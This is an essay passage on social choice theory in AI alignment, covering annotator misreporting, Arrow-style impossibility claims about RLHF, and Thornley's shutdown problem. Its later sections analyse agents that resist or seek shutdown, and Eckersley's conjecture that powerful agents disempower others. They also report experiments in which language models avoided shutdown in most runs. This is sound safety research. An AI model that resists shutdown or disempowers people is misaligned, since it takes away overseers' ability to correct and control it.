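A model's impact, $\psi$, is the average amount of each feature that its choices deliver, compared with choosing by coin toss. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gets welfare $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, which is linear in the impact. The possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the model with the highest total welfare is a standard optimization problem.

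Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people can't gain by lying if the model makes each decision by a vote in which extra support for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen. Random dictatorship is one such rule. A single model can usually give everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, because the model's random choices replace the random draw of a dictator.

More surprisingly, they show that standard training has the same property if annotators answer without error, the training questions match those the model gets in use, and the model chooses between two options with the probabilities it learned. The false report in the five-annotator example helped the annotator who made it because the last step of training turned small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. Without that step, the report would only make the model choose B less and C more,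 which the annotator doesn't want.

The drawback of random dictatorship is again that it ignores how much people care. Suppose a decision would bring 99 people a gain of 1 each and one person a loss of 1,000. Random dictatorship would make that decision 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit. A developer can instead maximize total welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it.

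They compared these rules on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, the trolley problems of the Moral Machine experiment, and chatbot responses. The choices about chatbot responses came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. In the other two datasets, people also disagreed about which features were good.

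On the chatbot data, standard training, random dictatorship and even maximizing total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. A welfare floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible welfare on all four datasets because none contained the extreme pattern in the theorem.

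Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these results from preferences they had fitted to each participant's choices. They didn't retrain a language model, and they described the chatbot responses with only 15 features. Their method also treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences, so a careful annotator counts for more in the total than a careless one who cares just as much. They didn't test whether people would lie. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that misreporting is not yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably matter more as AI systems make higher-stakes decisions.

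## Impossibility arguments about AI alignment and about single agents

Developers who borrow a remedy from social choice theory accept giving up one of Arrow's conditions. Some writers instead use the theorems to argue that AI *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act on human intentions and values, has limits that no remedy can remove. A theorem supports such an argument only if its conditions fit the case and we have good reason to insist on all of them.

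### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as those wishes agree. The AI would have to combine the extrapolated wishes of billions of people, and critics have argued that Arrow's theorem stands in the way. Their argument needs these premises:

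- People's extrapolated rankings could form any profile.
- The AI must produce a complete and transitive ranking for humanity.
- The ranking must satisfy Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship.

One reply is that people's preferences vary in strength, so the AI could use cardinal utilities instead of rankings. The critics answer with a theorem proved by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler in 1977. It covers rules that turn people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities into utilities for the group. If such a rule respects unanimity, responds continuously to changes in people's utilities and satisfies a cardinal form of independence, it has a dictator. The continuity condition applies to the rule, not to anybody's preferences, so it doesn't support some critics' inference that a different theory of human preferences, without a continuity axiom, might avoid the result.

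The critics are right that cardinal utilities alone don't help, as Sen had also shown. But the AI could still compare utilities between people, or violate independence as relative utilitarianism does. Arrow's observability argument for independence hardly applies to an AI that can work out what everybody would want under ideal conditions. Comparing people's utilities would still require a value judgment, even if the AI knew everything about their wishes.

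The proposal also doesn't require a complete ranking, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, by aashishreddy, describes a similar point that the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit make about aligning AI with society. They argue that Arrow's theorem still allows a partial ranking of widely shared values, such as avoiding loss of life, and that AI systems should respect fundamental rights where people disagree. The risk, as with Sen's rule, is that people agree on too little to settle most decisions.

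### Training by democratic feedback

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, treating annotators as voters who rank a model's outputs. Mishra requires the voting rule to satisfy Pareto, independence, transitivity and non-dictatorship, and concludes that there is "no unique voting rule" for training an AI democratically.

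Arrow's theorem doesn't show this. Other lists of conditions, such as Maskin's, treat voters equally and still single out one rule.

Mishra gives better evidence in an example. Suppose 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting elects output 2. Ranked-choice voting eliminates output 3 and then elects output 1 by 55% to 45%. (The paper swaps the two results.)

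Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw a more hopeful lesson from Arrow. They argue that a group can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes by weakening independence, and that many usable rules remain. Developers still have to choose one, as their example with 23 voters shows:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
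|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count elects C, ranked-choice voting elects A, and dropping the weakest majority in the cycle elects B. This supports Mishra's recommendation that companies disclose which voting rule they use, because two companies could hire annotators with identical opinions and still train different models if they used different rules.

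Mishra also uses Sen's liberal paradox to argue that no model can respect every user's private preferences. Two annotators, whom we can call Ann and Bob, rank three statements about a political party:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | It's complicated | It is fascist | It is not fascist |
| Bob | It is not fascist | It's complicated | It is fascist |

According to Mishra, respect for individual preferences puts "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", which leads to an inconsistency. But this is Bob's ranking. It is transitive, and it satisfies Pareto because Ann and Bob agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist".

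We can repair the example by supposing that Bob hates evasive answers and ranks the statements, from best to worst, "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated". If Ann decides between "complicated" and "fascist", and Bob decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", the group must rank "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist". But both now prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", so the group must also rank "fascist" above "not fascist", which completes a cycle.

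Even then, the case doesn't fit Sen's theorem well. What a model tells everybody about a political party isn't private to any annotator, unlike a person's choice of books. Each user could choose how the model talks to them, but the paradox would then arise only if users also cared what it told other people, as Prude cared about what Lewd read.

Mishra concludes that this kind of training will misalign a model with every user in some respect, and recommends building models for particular groups. But Sen's theorem implies only that conflicts arise in some profiles of preferences. Both his theorem and Arrow's also apply to groups of two, so making the group smaller isn't enough. A narrower model helps if its users want similar things, because similar preferences restrict the domain.

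Conitzer and colleagues compare building several AI models to a group of diners splitting up between restaurants. They warn that building several isn't always possible, since a government may need one system for all its citizens. Systems with different goals might also conflict with one another.

### Universal moral alignment

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single model can satisfy the moral standards of every culture. In their framework, each group g judges an action a in a context c to be acceptable, $M_g(c,a) = 1$, or unacceptable, $M_g(c,a) = 0$. The model chooses the action with probability $\pi(a \mid c)$. It is universally aligned if

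$$\pi(a \mid c) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; M_g(c,a) = 1 \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

They make three assumptions:

- Each group's judgments are consistent.
- In some context, two groups disagree about some action.
- At least one group accepts each action that the model might take.

It doesn't follow that universal alignment is impossible. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe. One group accepts both beef and lentils, and another accepts only lentils. They disagree about beef, but the model can suggest lentils every time. The argument needs the stronger assumption that in some context no action is acceptable to everyone. The conclusion then follows from the definition, without any theorem from social choice. Habib and colleagues include the third assumption to stop the model from simply refusing to answer, but it also allows a refusal if any group accepts one.

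They then suppose that each of N groups accepts a different action and rejects all others. They claim that, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, an algorithm that maximizes welfare or fairness will give each action a probability of 1/N, so every group will sometimes get an action it rejects. But that theorem is about misreporting under rules that don't use chance to pick a winner. If each group gets 1 from its own action and 0 from the others, every lottery over the N actions has the same expected total, so equal chances are required by treating the groups equally, not by maximizing welfare. Under the definition, a group that gets the action it accepts half the time is also no better served than one that never does.

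A version with degrees of approval is more informative. Suppose each group values its own action at 1 and all others at ε, and is satisfied if the average value is at least τ. With equal chances, each group gets

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N},$$

which falls below τ when N is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, two groups get 0.6 each and are satisfied, but three get 0.47 and are not. However, this assumes that there is no compromise. If all three groups valued some other action at 0.6, the model could satisfy everyone by always choosing it.

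The argument's remaining point is that if no response is acceptable to everyone, more data or a larger model won't produce one. Habib and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers need fair procedures for handling disagreement and tests of how models treat minorities. But their argument doesn't show how often no response is acceptable to everyone.

### One person with several criteria

Arrow's theorem doesn't require the rankings to come from different people. In 1954 Kenneth May used it to study how one person combines several criteria. He asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners, and the choices of 17 students formed a cycle. This is what we would expect from someone who prefers whichever partner is better on more criteria:

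| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Best | Worst | Middle |
| y | Middle | Best | Worst |
| z | Worst | Middle | Best |

Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May took Arrow's theorem to show more generally that we should expect intransitive preferences when criteria "pull in different directions".

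But nobody has to choose by counting criteria. A person can decide how much extra wealth would make up for worse looks, and add up the results. Robbins objected to making such comparisons between people because he doubted that we can know other minds, but his objection doesn't apply to a person comparing only her own reasons. May's account might explain why people's preferences form cycles, but it doesn't show that they must.

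The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when the criteria are moral values. A voting rule has to handle many profiles because voters could have ranked the same options differently. But a moral criterion's ranking of the same options is fixed. If admitting a mistake is more honest than hiding it, it remains so however the two compare in kindness or loyalty. A rule for combining moral criteria therefore has only one profile to handle, so it needn't satisfy unrestricted domain.

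Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that if we treat fit to the data, simplicity and scope as voters, Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories. Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the theorem may not apply, because a criterion such as simplicity can rank the same theories in only one way.

Morreau had also shown in 2014 that impossibility theorems about a single profile can sometimes apply to theory choice. As Samuelson's critics had found, such theorems need a neutrality condition, which here requires a scientist to rank two pairs of theories the same way whenever the criteria do. She has good reason to reject this condition, because she may accept a slightly more complicated theory that fits the data much better but reject a far more complicated one that fits slightly better. Statisticians quantify this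 trade-off with tools such as the Akaike information criterion, which favours adding a parameter to a model if this raises the logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an AI system's ethical principles could also take the place of voters. Hurley's reply is weaker here. Helpfulness ranks the possible responses to any one prompt in only one way, but across many prompts the principles may agree and conflict in every possible pattern. A rule that uses only the rankings, not the content of the responses, has to handle all these patterns. Developers can avoid the problem by also considering how much more helpful or less honest one response is than another.

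### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from ethics instead of voting. He thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they may be able to compare people's preferences. He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. One of them uses four conditions, which we can illustrate by starting with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 100:

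| New population | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 people at 101, plus a million at 1 | Dominance addition | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse |
| 1,001,000 people at 2 | Inequality aversion | If enough people are at the bottom, spreading welfare equally at a level slightly above theirs is at least as good |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | Egalitarian dominance | An equal population is better than one of the same size in which everyone is worse off |
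| The original 1,000 people at 100 | Quality | Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare |

Suppose 100 counts as very high welfare, 3 counts as very low, and a million people are enough for the second step. Each population is then at least as good as the one before it, and the third step is a strict improvement, yet the sequence ends with the population it began with. So no complete and transitive ranking can meet all four conditions.

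An AI that maximizes a utility function has such a ranking, so it must violate at least one condition. Eckersley points out that this is also true if the AI learns the function from people.

He suggests leaving some pairs of populations unranked. The AI must leave at least two of the comparisons open, because if it leaves only the last pair unranked, the other three steps and transitivity still put the large population above the original one, which violates the quality condition. Another way is to give the AI probabilities for several complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a probability of 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, the bound is 1/n.

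We could instead reject a condition. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare would reject the quality condition, since a large enough population at 3 has a higher total than 1,000 people at 100. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into an AI while people disagree so much about it. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but the impossibility theorem itself isn't, since one of its four conditions may be wrong.

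An AI with gaps in its ranking also needs some other way to choose. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision, choose at random or do more research, but he admits that none of these is ideal. A series of random choices can also leave the AI worse off. If A is better than B, but the AI can't rank either of them against C, it might exchange A for C and later exchange C for B. It can avoid this by remembering A and refusing anything worse, but its choice between B and C then depends on what it had before.

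Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others. He expects agents that are uncertain about their goals to do this only to those who probably threaten a wide range of goals. He proves neither conjecture, and the exception in the second is large, since anyone who can switch an agent off threatens almost any goal it might have.

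### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why this is difficult.

In the first, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose it thinks that the chance of a press is 10% in the first case, 1% in the second and 90% in the third. Let U be what it expects if the button stays unpressed, and P what it expects if somebody presses it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions about the agent:

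- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of something better.
- If it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- It predicts its own later choices and plans accordingly.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, except for what happens as a result.

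If the agent prefers U to P, it will prevent the button from being pressed, because this gives it a 99% chance of U instead of 90%. If it prefers P, it will try to get the button pressed.

An agent that was always indifferent between U and P would be safe, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent won't always be indifferent. Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between shutting down with one coin and carrying on to collect three, and that it prefers four coins to three. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it must prefer carrying on for four coins to shutting down with one. It will therefore resist shutdown whenever four coins are available. The third theorem implies that patient agents will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses.

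Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers four coins to three if both take equally long, but has no preference between a short history and a long one, however many coins each contains. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain when one of the options improves. If tampering with the button would leave the agent with fewer coins whatever the length of its history, the agent has a reason not to tamper.

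*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and studies a game in which a robot can block or cause its own shutdown.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The researchers measured *neutrality*, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and *usefulness*:

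$$\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{\text{coins the agent collects on average in length } l}{\text{most coins it could expect to collect in length } l}.$$

The agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this measure doesn't count everything an agent gives up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short history or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, but still gets a perfect usefulness score. The number of coins it loses can grow without limit as the long history offers more of them. With two lengths it can't lose more than half of the possible coins, but with ten equally likely lengths it could lose nearly 90%. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

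Thorstad would rather drop the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. An agent that respects people's wishes will care about tampering once somebody has asked it to shut down. A request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, so the agent may come to prefer P to U. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering, and that we can't count on agents always doing what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent that often disobeyed people could still avoid causing a catastrophe once they had emphatically warned it.

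Experiments give some support to both. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind found that explaining how to comply stopped three leading models from resisting at all.

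Schlatter and colleagues didn't test whether models would resist shutdown when continuing would do serious harm. Thorstad's solution works only if the agent cares enough about people's wishes, and a shutdown button is most useful when we can't be sure that the agent does.

### Choosing an agent's preferences

Eckersley and Thornley both give up a complete ranking, as some theorists did in response to Arrow. But a voting rule has to work for whatever preferences voters have. If it must also satisfy independence and Pareto, giving up completeness puts an oligarchy in control. A designer can choose an agent's preferences directly, so she doesn't need a rule that works for every profile. She can also choose which options the agent leaves unranked. An unranked pair of candidates is a problem for a committee that has to fill a post, but a designer may want an agent to have no preference about being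 shut down. She has less freedom if the agent acts for many people, because she can't choose what they want.

The designer of an agent also has to train it to have the right preferences, and may not succeed, whereas a committee that adopts the Borda count can be sure of what its rule will do. Thornley therefore asks two questions about each condition in his theorems: could we train a useful agent to violate it, and would violating it help keep the agent shutdownable? In 2024 he wrote that, on a quick look, there was no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.
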